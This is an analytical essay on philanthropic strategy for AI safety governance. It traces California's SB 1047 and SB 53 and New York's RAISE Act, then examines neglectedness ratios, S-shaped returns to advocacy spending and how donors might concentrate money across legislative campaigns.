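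Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. An override would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had won, and the legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of large systems. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

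### The expert group and SB 53

Newsom then commissioned a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report, in June 2025, covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

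Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, but this vote is a poor comparison with the 32 to 1 for SB 1047. According to Bennett's (2025) *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*, the bill at that stage dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 1047 would also have set up. Wiener added the main safety duties in the Assembly, which passed the expanded bill 59 to 7, and the Senate accepted it 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

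| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a shutdown capability | Published, on ten listed topics, with no set standard |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
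| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incidents | Reported to the attorney general | Reported to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | For harm or imminent danger, 10% of the cost of the training compute, rising to 30% | $1 million per violation |

If a model's training compute cost $100 million, SB 1047's penalty for a first offence could have reached $10 million.

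The bill's sponsors were still weakening it between July and September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which had approved the bill 10 to 0 in July, they dropped independent audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee called the result "very light-touch".

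SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised but dropped most of SB 1047's strict duties, which suggests that the strictness was a larger obstacle than the threshold. Support in the final Senate vote was almost the same for both bills, and SB 53 did not need its 11 extra Assembly votes to pass, so only the governor's decision changed.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Bores, later a candidate for Congress, sponsored it with state senator Andrew Gounardes.

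MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes "chapter amendments", changes that a New York governor negotiates with legislative leaders and a bill's sponsor after the bill has passed. Governor Kathy Hochul could therefore sign the AI safety bill in return for a promise to rewrite it.

Hochul opened with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators would not accept it as it stood, and won back some of their original bill:

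| | As the legislature passed it | As agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Set by the cost of computing | Set by revenue |
| Unsafe models | No release | A warning in the safety plan |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for imminent threats | Within 72 hours of an incident or a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

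The deal also created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Hochul signed the original text on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would replace much of it. The replacement became law on March 27, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026).

SB 53 gave Hochul a law to sign that a large state had already tested politically, and it gave her a low opening offer in this negotiation. Bores called SB 53 "merely a first step". The 72-hour deadline supports that view, but the penalties, which were cut to a tenth of their original size, do not.

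### Text, allies and enemies

The drafting work on SB 1047 was still useful after the veto, because SB 53 reused the bill's 10²⁶ threshold, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The campaign's organisers also stayed involved. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), published on the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised further work on AI safety legislation. The last two groups went on to sponsor SB 53. Wiener also became well enough known to AI safety donors to be Neyman's second choice for donations in 2026.

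It is harder to tell whether the defeat won new allies. Anthropic had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047 but supported SB 53, writing that it had considered the lessons of the first attempt. In its letter, the company praised the new bill for requiring disclosure instead of technical mandates, so it may simply have preferred a weaker bill. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported two California laws on AI auditors in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Those laws set rules for auditors, which is much less than SB 1047 asked of developers.

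The opposition grew. Within 15 months of the veto, Republicans in Congress had tried to freeze state AI laws, Leading the Future had formed, and President Trump had issued an order against state AI laws. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026) note in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after that order. Gounardes's office complained of millions in lobbying by technology companies, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

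SB 1047 probably contributed to this reaction, but so did every other state bill. Leading the Future formed after New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, so the industry was responding to successful campaigns as well as failed ones. A bill that dies quietly in committee is unlikely to provoke a super PAC. The risk of making enemies is greatest for bills that pass or nearly pass, and a donor should account for it whether the campaign wins or loses.

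### Would SB 53 have passed anyway?

SB 1047 arguably helped SB 53 pass. The strongest link between the two bills is the expert group that Newsom commissioned after the veto, whose report SB 53 drew on. Without SB 1047, Newsom would have had less reason to commission the group, and Wiener would have had no report to cite.

On the other reading, conditions had changed enough that such a law would have passed without the earlier fight. Leading companies already published safety policies, and Anthropic wrote in its letter that SB 53 would formalise existing practice. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. New York passed a stronger bill three months before California passed SB 53. Even the California Chamber of Commerce, when it thanked Newsom for the veto, said it expected work on new standards the following year (CalChamber (2024)).

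The second reading is weaker than it looks, because several of its examples may be effects of SB 1047. New York's sponsors could learn from the California bill, and the Chamber was writing on the day the governor promised to continue. But the second reading explains why the law that passed required so little of companies. SB 1047 probably brought a disclosure law forward and shaped its details, while the companies' existing practices made that law easy to accept.

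The difference affects the size of *L*. Suppose SB 53 does a fifth as much good as SB 1047 would have done. If the failed campaign raised the chance of a law like SB 53 from 30% to 80%, it achieved a tenth of the good it sought. If such a law would have passed two years later anyway, the campaign gained only two years of a weak law.

Better evidence could narrow this down:

- Newsom's staff and the group's members could say whether he had planned such a group before SB 1047 reached him. He had already ordered risk studies of AI in 2023.
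- A comparison of drafts could show how much of SB 53 came from SB 1047, and how much from the expert report and company policies.
- States with no earlier defeat could serve as a control, but only if their legislators had not copied California. Illinois would not qualify, since its 2026 law borrows heavily from SB 53 and the RAISE Act.
- A researcher could take several hundred vetoed California bills and count how many returned as law within two years, then do the same for similar bills that died in committee.

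The last test would be the most useful for donors because it would give a base rate. Individual cases vary. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed another Wiener bill, which covered the companies that manage drug benefits for insurers. He signed a revised version in October 2025. After he vetoed a bill to create a state housing authority, its author had to reintroduce it in a later session. Vetoed bills also start with more support than bills that die in committee, so the researcher would have to compare bills with similar early support.

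### From a step to a staircase

The California and New York bills changed in strength as their sponsors sought support. The return on advocacy rises in a single step if a bill's text is fixed, but if sponsors can drop provisions until the bill passes, more effort leads to a stronger law and the return rises in stages.

Suppose a bill has four provisions, and each needs more support than the last:

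| Strongest provision that passes | Total spending needed | Value of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | $2 million | $20 million |
| Incident reports | $4 million | $40 million |
| Independent audits | $7 million | $70 million |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | $10 million | $100 million |

A campaign with $5 million achieves nothing if the sponsors insist on the whole bill, but wins a law worth $40 million if they bargain. A sixth million adds nothing in either case, while a seventh adds $30 million in value if they bargain and nothing if they hold out. Details such as fines and deadlines can change in much smaller steps, so returns can rise more gradually with spending. A reporting deadline, for example, can be set at 15 days or 72 hours.

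The chance to bargain also helps opponents. If they know sponsors will accept less, they can ask for cuts even to a bill that would have passed unchanged. The RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unsafe models after both houses had approved the bill by wide margins.

Advocates can make further gains after a law passes. Illinois enacted a requirement for annual independent audits in July 2026, ten months after California's sponsors had given up theirs. MeriTalk reported that the bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the law is modelled substantially on the California and New York laws and that audits start in January 2028. A weak law in one state can therefore be a starting point for a stronger one elsewhere, but it can also weaken a stronger bill, as Hochul's opening offer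 shows.

### When the weaker law is too weak

Returns rise in several steps only if each version of the law does some good. This is doubtful for catastrophic risk, because a company that publishes a plan and carries on as before is no safer. If safety plans and incident reports achieve nothing without audits, the first two rows of the table are worth zero, and a campaign with $5 million again achieves nothing. There is then a single threshold again, but it depends on what the law requires instead of on whether one passes. A donor who gives plans and reports an even chance of working without audits should value them at $20 million, not $40 million.

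SB 53 is arguably above that minimum because it makes companies legally answerable for their own safety plans and protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic argued that without it, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

But the law lets developers set their own risk thresholds, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model, or theft of one, counts only if it causes death or injury. The 2026 hacking incidents would probably have qualified only if a model had deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If the law doesn't cover such incidents, regulators get little warning of worse ones.

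## How to read a neglectedness ratio when returns are lumpy

A donor who cannot estimate a campaign's threshold may instead compare how much money or how many people each field already has. Whether a high neglectedness ratio favors giving to the more neglected field depends on the shape of the returns curve and where that field is on it.

### One ratio, two curves

The example at the start compared a research field that receives $200 million with a governance field that receives $50 million, a ratio of 4. If scale times tractability is 100 units of good for both fields, then under the logarithmic formula the next $1 million does 0.5 units of good in research and 2 in governance.

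Suppose instead that all the governance money goes towards one law. The law would do 530 units of good, equal to the formula's total for the research field so far (100 × ln 200). Advocates expect it to need about $100 million, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $15 million. The expected return is now an S-curve that is steepest at $100 million.

At $50 million, the governance field is 3.3 standard deviations short. Another million adds about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of passage, which is worth 0.05 units of good, a ninth as much as the same million would do in research. At $90 million, the field is only two thirds of a standard deviation short. Another million then adds about 2.1 percentage points, which is worth 11 units, 23 times as much as in research.

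The table shows the value of the next governance dollar as a multiple of the next research dollar.

| Governance funding | Logarithmic curve (same as the neglectedness ratio) | S-curve, standard deviation $15 million | S-curve, standard deviation $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| $90 million | 2.2 | 23 | 13 |
| $100 million | 2.0 | 28 | 14 |
| $150 million | 1.3 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

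As governance funding grows from $50 million to $90 million, the neglectedness ratio falls by almost half, while the next dollar becomes about 200 times more valuable. A donor who followed the ratio would be less inclined to give just as additional money became more useful. With a standard deviation of $30 million, the ratio is nearly right at $50 million but still much too low near the threshold.

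The threshold can also change while the ratio stays the same. If the law needed about $60 million instead of $100 million, the ratio would still be 4, but a field with $50 million would be two thirds of a standard deviation short of the threshold, and its next dollar would do 23 times as much good as a research dollar. A small field may therefore be an excellent opportunity or too small to win anything, and a donor needs an estimate of the threshold to know which.

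### Published counts of people and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that there are 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 489 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The ratio is 1.3, down from 3 in 2022, when the estimates were 300 and 100. If the two fields are equal in scale and tractability, the logarithmic formula makes an extra person in governance worth three in technical research in 2022 but only 1.3 in 2025.

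The counts are rough. McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from its website and guessed how many of them worked on AI safety. The list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of them belong on it. The technical list includes Apart Research twice. Correcting either error would change the ratio by less than 0.1.

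Larger gaps are possible where people do safety work without belonging to a safety organisation, as one academic pointed out in the comments. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, it is 210 more than the 90 technical staff McAleese counts at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and adding them would raise the ratio to 1.7.

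The definition of governance matters more than any of these errors. Only 79 of the 489 non-technical staff work for organisations that McAleese classes as advocacy. Another 50 work for the European AI Office, which enforces an existing law. A donor who wants to know how many people are trying to win new laws might therefore compare the 620 technical staff with those 79, a ratio of 7.8.

Measured by funding, the ratio is again 1.3. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which compiles the field's grants and other events since 2005, records $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance in 2023. But it also records $326 million over the years for field-building, such as fellowships and regranting funds. That money would far outweigh the difference between the two if it were assigned to either.

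Both fields have changed a lot since then. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A single grant can now change the totals. In July, Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is nearly nine times the governance money in the 2023 count. Its public grants database leaves this grant out, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

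Manifund expects 13 funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025, though it counts some grants twice. It does not separate technical work from governance, so its figures can't be used to calculate an up-to-date ratio. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports one large sum on the governance side. The group backs stronger AI rules and runs several super PACs.

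| What the donor counts | Technical | Governance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2022 | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Staff, 2025 | 620 | 489 | 1.3 |
| Staff, 2025, advocacy groups only on the governance side | 620 | 79 | 7.8 |
| Grants, 2023 | $24.6 million | $18.4 million | 1.3 |
| Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments against Public First Action's funds to June | Over $1 billion | Over $80 million | About 12 |

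The last row compares a year's grants with one group's fundraising, and some of the $1 billion trains people who will work on governance. Still, a donor could defend each row as a comparison of technical work with governance, and the logarithmic formula would make the next governance dollar or person anywhere from 1.3 to 12 times as valuable as the next technical one, depending on the row. The right count depends on the decision. Someone funding a campaign for a bill should count the people and money that can win votes for it, which may not include a think tank's research staff.

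A field can also look neglected when measured by people and crowded when measured by money, or the reverse. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to run them, and its own staff are short of time. In an EA Forum post, Feng warns that extra funding may achieve little in such a field while another skilled person achieves a lot. A commenter from 80,000 Hours suggested combining the two measures by multiplying the square root of funding by the square root of talent. Under this formula, if funding triples and the number of people stays the same, the next person adds 73% more to the field's effective resources than before, and the next dollar adds 42% less.

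### When opponents spend too

None of these counts includes people working against a proposal. A group lobbying for audits may face companies lobbying against audits, while a malaria charity has no such opponents. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the 80,000 Hours framework, gives the example of nuclear power as a response to climate change. If its supporters and opponents cancel each other out, all their spending still counts as resources devoted to climate change, so the problem looks less neglected even though nobody has made any progress.

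Gordon Tullock, who asked why there is so little money in politics, also devised a simple model of a contest. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If safety groups spend *a* and their opponents spend *b*, the safety groups' chance is

*P* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

and the slope, which gives the value of their next dollar, is *b* / (*a* + *b*)². Suppose safety groups spend $10 million in each of three fights:

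| Opponents spend | Safety groups' chance of winning | Points added by their next million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 91% | 0.8 |
| $10 million | 50% | 2.4 |
| $100 million | 9% | 0.8 |

The safety groups spend the same amount in every row, so the three fights look equally neglected if you count only their money. Counting both sides' spending makes the first fight look the most neglected, since it has attracted only $11 million. But the next million does three times as much in the second fight as in the first, because the sides in the second are evenly matched.

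The two sides spend very different amounts on federal lobbying. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) found that 11 large technology, social media and AI companies, together with leading trade associations, spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026. Six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter. Spending by the AI specialists is rising fastest. POGO counts about $37 million in federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

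On the safety side, Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and early 2026, according to Legis1 (2026). The companies in Issue One's count spent about 50 times as much per month.

That figure exaggerates the imbalance, because the companies also lobby on other subjects, such as children's safety online. If only a fifth of their spending concerned AI rules, the imbalance would be 10 to 1. Americans for Responsible Innovation is also just one group. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* describes two others, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which hired lobbyists in Nebraska. Federal disclosures do not cover lobbying in the states.

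The companies also disagree. POGO notes that some favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on subjects that included AI safety standards and export controls. That is about five times what Americans for Responsible Innovation spends in a typical quarter. Counting Anthropic's money on the safety side cuts the imbalance from about 50 to 1 to about 8 to 1. That choice is debatable, since Hashim judged Anthropic's draft federal bill to be much weaker than a rival bill.

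Estimates of the industry's total also vary with the method. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. That includes fees from all clients, whichever side they took.

The AI companies' advantage is much smaller in election money than in lobbying. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, had $125 million in February, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), while Public First Action had raised $80 million by June.

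In Tullock's model, each side's marginal return is proportional to what the other side spends, so when industry outspends safety groups 50 to 1, the next safety dollar changes the odds 50 times as much as the next industry dollar. This restates the neglectedness rule and shares its weakness of giving even a tiny campaign high returns. If senators ignore a group until it can reach their voters, the first safety dollars may achieve nothing at 50 to 1, and the next dollar would be more useful where spending is closer to even.

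### Reasons to doubt the rule

Other donors' choices are another reason for caution. If all donors wanted the same things and had the same information, they would move money to fields where the last dollar did more good, until it did equal good everywhere. A ratio of 4 would then not help a newcomer choose, and a field with no funding would be a bad choice, because every donor would already have considered it and found something better.

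AI safety is closer to this extreme than most causes. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 giving in Manifund's list, and it funds both technical and policy work. A newcomer who wants to favour governance needs a reason to think this funder has misjudged the balance or cannot act on its judgement. One reason is that US tax law discourages private foundations from funding lobbying and forbids them to support candidates. Neglect caused by a legal restriction is a better sign for a newcomer than neglect by funders who looked closely and declined.

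The rule also depends on diminishing returns. Economists have good reason to expect these of companies in competitive markets, because a company whose returns rise with size can borrow, expand and undercut its rivals until the gains run out. An advocacy group cannot borrow against a law that may never pass, and its donors rarely know whether its returns are rising. Without the same pressure to expand, a governance field could stay for years on the lower half of the S-curve, where returns are still rising.

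Feng argues that returns diminish reliably where work is modular, additive and independent, such as handing out bednets. He gives passing legislation as an example of work that needs a large investment before it brings any benefit. His main example of an apparently crowded field is solar energy. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, but solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, and each new investment still lowers the cost of later ones. State AI laws work somewhat similarly, since New York and Illinois borrowed from California's SB 53, which made their own laws easier to pass.

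*Against neglectedness* argues that early and late contributions are equally valuable in what it calls clustered value problems, where progress yields little until the last piece is in place, as in eradicating a disease. Its reasoning is that the work needs a fixed total and someone has to do every part. This is true only if the work gets finished. If passing a bill takes $100 million and its supporters run out of money at $60 million, the money they spent does not produce a law.

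A new field also needs groundwork before it can make much progress. *A cause can be too neglected* illustrates this with animal welfare issues that almost nobody works on, such as baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes. There is no earlier research to build on, every employee is a beginner, and potential supporters have never heard of the subject. The post calls this a minor argument against starting work on a new cause, because learning whether the cause is promising is also valuable.

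AI governance has probably done most of its set-up work. It has hundreds of staff, experienced lobbyists and several enacted laws to copy. If the field is still too small, it is more likely because it has too little money to get a strong federal law passed.

A commenter on the same post made a useful suggestion to measure neglectedness for a gift of a particular size instead of for one dollar. In the S-curve example, a donor who gives $1 million to governance when the field has $50 million does a ninth as much good as the same gift would in research. A donor who gives $50 million raises the chance of passage from almost zero to 50%, which is worth 265 units. The same $50 million would add only 22 units in research, so for this donor governance is 12 times better.

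### What survives across a whole field

Defenders of the rule reply with Cotton-Barratt's argument about fields that contain many problems of different difficulty. Suppose that four AI laws would do equal good and cost $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and $80 million to pass. Advocates who start with the cheapest win the first after spending a total of $10 million, the second at $30 million, the third at $70 million and the fourth at $150 million. Total spending roughly doubles with each additional law, so the field's returns roughly follow the logarithmic curve even though the return on each law is a step.

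The ratio is a fair guide in this field for a donor planning to spend $40 million, but not for one with $1 million. After the second law, the next $40 million wins a third and the $80 million after that wins a fourth, so returns per dollar halve. The next $1 million wins nothing unless the field happens to be within $1 million of the next law. The ratio is also a poor guide if the fourth law matters far more than the others, which is the exception that Cotton-Barratt set aside.

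Another defence is that returns must eventually diminish, since nobody can reduce a risk below zero. That is also true of an S-curve, which flattens at the top, so a donor needs to know whether the field has reached the flat part yet. Studies that find lobbying more effective on issues the public ignores do not settle this, because they compare different issues. Diminishing returns means that a second dollar achieves less than the first on the same issue.

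In the comments on *Against neglectedness*, Caspar Oesterheld linked to a critique that also argues that some problems yield benefits only once they are completely solved. A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation's overall judgements already allowed for Oesterheld's points, and that these probably narrowed the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing the order. That is plausible when one field receives hundreds of times more money than another, because a large gap remains even after a large error in the shape of the curve. The error in the two-curve example was up to 36 times at $50 million, which is too small to reverse a thousandfold ratio but more than enough to reverse the ratio of 1.3 between technical safety and governance.

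### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed judging neglectedness by values instead of resources. On this view, an outcome is neglected to the extent that the donor values it more than other people who could bring it about do. Because those people care less about the result, they will have left good opportunities untouched, whatever the shape of the returns.

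Suppose a law would cost $100 million to pass and is worth $500 million to a donor. If everyone else together would pay at most $60 million for it, they won't fund it, and the donor has a real opportunity. If the others also value it at $500 million and still haven't passed it, the law probably costs more than it seems, or each of them is waiting for someone else to pay. This reasoning applies equally well whether returns come in a step or along a smooth curve, because it compares only the total cost with the total value.

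This test makes some technical work look less neglected. Companies have their own reasons to want models that do what users ask. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came out of safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become standard practice. A donor who funded more of it now would mostly be paying for work that companies would do anyway.

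Few companies have a similar reason to pay for mandatory audits of themselves. Senators answer to their own states' voters, not to foreigners or future generations, who would also suffer in a catastrophe. A donor who cares about all of them therefore values a law on catastrophic risk more than senators do. By this test, governance is more neglected than a staff ratio of 1.3 suggests. Alignment research with no commercial use could be just as neglected.

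The test doesn't show whether the donor can afford to make up the difference. In the example, others might give $60 million, so the donor would have to add at least $40 million, which someone with $1 million cannot do. Opponents' values also matter, since companies that would pay $200 million to defeat the law could raise the cost of passing it far above $100 million. Values are also hard to measure, because polls rarely record what people would give up to get what they want.

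### Questions the ratio leaves out

A donor who has a neglectedness ratio for governance still needs to ask:

- **What is the money supposed to win, and how far away is it?** "Governance" has no threshold, but a particular bill does.
- **How uncertain is that distance?** If the advocates asking for money cannot say what would make them raise or lower their estimate, the uncertainty is probably wide and the ratio more useful.
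- **What will the field have when the decision comes?** Coefficient Giving is planning for a possible wave of new philanthropic money. In the S-curve example, a field that has $50 million today and will have $90 million before the vote should count as having $90 million.
- **Who will respond?** An industry that has ignored a bill may start spending once it looks likely to pass.
- **What is scarce?** If a group already has money but no one who knows the committee's staff, a career may be worth more than a donation.
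- **Why have informed donors stayed away?** The best person to ask is a grantmaker who turned the project down. A legal restriction or a difference in values is encouraging, while a belief that the bill is hopeless should lower the donor's estimate of its chances.

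## Concentrating or spreading resources for catastrophic-risk governance

A donor who has chosen governance still has to decide how many campaigns to fund. If returns are logarithmic, spreading the money does more good, because each gift to a campaign lowers the value of the next and further money is soon better used elsewhere. If returns follow an S-curve, spreading the money may leave every campaign short of its threshold.

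### Two equally good bills

Suppose a donor can split money evenly between two equally valuable bills or spend it all on one. Both have the same numbers as the earlier Senate bill. Each needs 60 votes and is expected to get 50, with a standard deviation of 3, and each extra vote costs $1 million. The expected number of laws is the sum of the two bills' chances of reaching 60 votes, if we ignore the House and the president for now.

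Splitting $10 million evenly brings each bill to 55 expected votes and a 4.8% chance of passing, for a total of 0.10 expected laws. Spending it all on one bill gives that bill a 50% chance and leaves the other close to zero, for 0.50 expected laws.

| Budget | Standard deviation | Expected laws, even split | Expected laws, all on one bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| $15 million | 3 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
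| $20 million | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $25 million | 3 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| $10 million | 10 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Concentrating money on one bill passes far more laws on average than splitting it between two when the budget is small, but fewer when the budget is large. At exactly $20 million, the division makes no difference. For example, spending $15 million on one bill and $5 million on the other gives them 95.2% and 4.8% chances of passing, which add up to one expected law. In the last row, the donor knows so little about the vote count that the choice hardly matters.

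The two plans still carry different risks at $20 million. If the bills pass or fail independently, an even split has a 25% chance of producing no law and a 25% chance of producing two, while concentrating almost certainly produces one. A donor who thinks the first law would do most of the good should concentrate. The even split is better if the laws only work together, for example if one requires hiring licensed auditors and the other creates the body that licenses them.

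### How many campaigns to fund

The best amount to spend on one campaign is the amount that gives the highest average return. If *F*(*x*) is the chance of passage after spending *x*, the average gain per dollar is (*F*(*x*) − *F*(0)) / *x*. This rises for as long as the next dollar adds more than the average so far, and it peaks where the two are equal:

*F*′(*x*) = (*F*(*x*) − *F*(0)) / *x*

On a graph, this is the point where a straight line from the start of the curve just touches the curve. For the bill above, it is about $13.6 million, which gives an 88% chance of passage, an average of 6.5 percentage points per million. A donor who stops at $10 million gets an average of only 5 points per million.

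Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis (2022), in *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives*, proved how best to divide a budget among any number of efforts with identical S-curves like this one. They were studying redistricting, where the chance that a district elects a Black representative is an S-curve in the share of its voters who are Black. The number of efforts to fund is the budget divided by the best amount for one effort, rounded either up or down. Each of these gets an equal share and the rest get nothing. If there is enough money to take every effort past the best amount, all of them get equal shares.

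A donor with $41 million and five such bills could therefore fund three:

| Bills funded | Money for each | Expected laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20.5 million | 2.00 |
| 3 | $13.7 million | 2.67 |
| 4 | $10.25 million | 2.13 |
| 5 | $8.2 million | 1.37 |

Funding all five bills produces about half as many laws as funding three, so the practical rule is to fund one campaign past the steep part of its returns curve before starting the next.

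The rule assumes that the donor has nothing else to spend the money on. A donor with $18 million and only these bills to choose from should give it all to one bill, although the last $4.4 million raises that bill's chance of passing only from 88% to 99.6%. A donor with other options should probably stop near $13.6 million.

Real bills differ in cost and value, which makes it harder to calculate the best way to divide a budget among them. Udell and Boyd (2014) showed in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* that dividing a budget among differing S-curves is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But their own method quickly finds near-optimal answers to practical problems. A donor comparing a dozen bills could do the calculation on a laptop, but estimating the curves would be harder.

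### A substitute for the next dollar

The simplest rule, to give each million wherever it adds most, can fail badly here. Suppose the donor's second bill is also expected to get 50 votes, but with a standard deviation of 10. The next million would add 2.5 percentage points to the uncertain bill's chance of passing and 0.09 to the other's, so it goes to the uncertain bill. Each later million goes there too, because a million would add more to the other bill's chance only after that bill had received earlier funding. After $13.6 million, the uncertain bill's chance has risen by 48 points, while the same money would have raised the other's by 88.

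One substitute looks at whole attempts, much as venture capital investors look at start-ups. It asks four things about each project:

1. How much good would it do in a reasonable best case?
2. What would a real attempt cost, meaning the amount beyond which more money no longer improves the odds by much?
3. How likely is the best case at that level of spending?
4. What is the average return, which is the good multiplied by the chance and divided by the cost?

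The donor funds the project with the highest average return that fits the budget, then does the same with the remaining money. For example, suppose spending $13.6 million gives an 88% chance of passing a federal law worth $500 million, an expected return of about $32 per dollar. Spending $2 million gives a 60% chance of passing a state law worth $100 million, an expected return of $30 per dollar. A donor with $20 million should fund the federal campaign first and then campaigns in up to three similar states. For a donor with $5 million, state campaigns are much better, because the federal campaign would return less than $5 per dollar at that budget.

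This method works best when the budget is much larger than the cost of a typical attempt and the projects barely affect one another. It also makes small errors in the estimated chance of success expensive. If the federal bill's real chance at that price is 80%, its return drops to $29 per dollar and all $13.6 million should have gone elsewhere. On a concave curve, an error of that size would have shifted only a small part of the budget. The method also counts only the best case, so it undervalues campaigns that can settle for a weaker law. The people asking for the money usually supply the estimate of success.

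### Several funders and one threshold

Few donors can pay for a whole attempt. If five donors with $3 million each fund five different bills, each bill has about a 1% chance of passing, whereas a single bill funded by all five would have a 95% chance. Each donor might still be choosing sensibly given what the others do. For this reason, the philosopher Alexander Dietz, whose objection Freiman discusses, argues that altruists who look for their own best gift will miss joint projects that would do more good.

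Having several good options makes it harder for donors to reach a threshold. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014), in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, put students in groups of four and gave each of them 55 tokens a round. A project paid everyone a return if the group gave it at least 132 tokens, and otherwise the contributions were lost. With one project to fund, students gave an average of 37 tokens each, more than the 33 needed from each. With four identical projects they gave 28, so the average group would have missed the threshold even if it had put all its contributions into one project.

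The problem disappeared when one project paid a visibly higher bonus than the other three. Highlighting one of four identical projects at random seemed to help a little, though the effect was too small to be sure of. When the highlighted project paid slightly less than the others, groups mostly ignored it in favor of the better-paying ones, even though it was easier to agree on. The experiment had 12 groups of students per version, playing for about €20 each, so the sizes of the effects will not carry over to philanthropy, but the mechanism probably will. Congress has several overlapping bills on frontier AI, and donors who cannot tell which is best may back different ones or wait.

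The simplest way around this is a lottery. Each of the five donors puts $3 million into a pot, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all $15 million goes. A donor giving alone raises a bill's chance of passing by about 1 percentage point, whereas the lottery gives each donor a one-in-five chance of raising it by 95 points, or 19 points on average. The donors do not have to agree on a bill beforehand.

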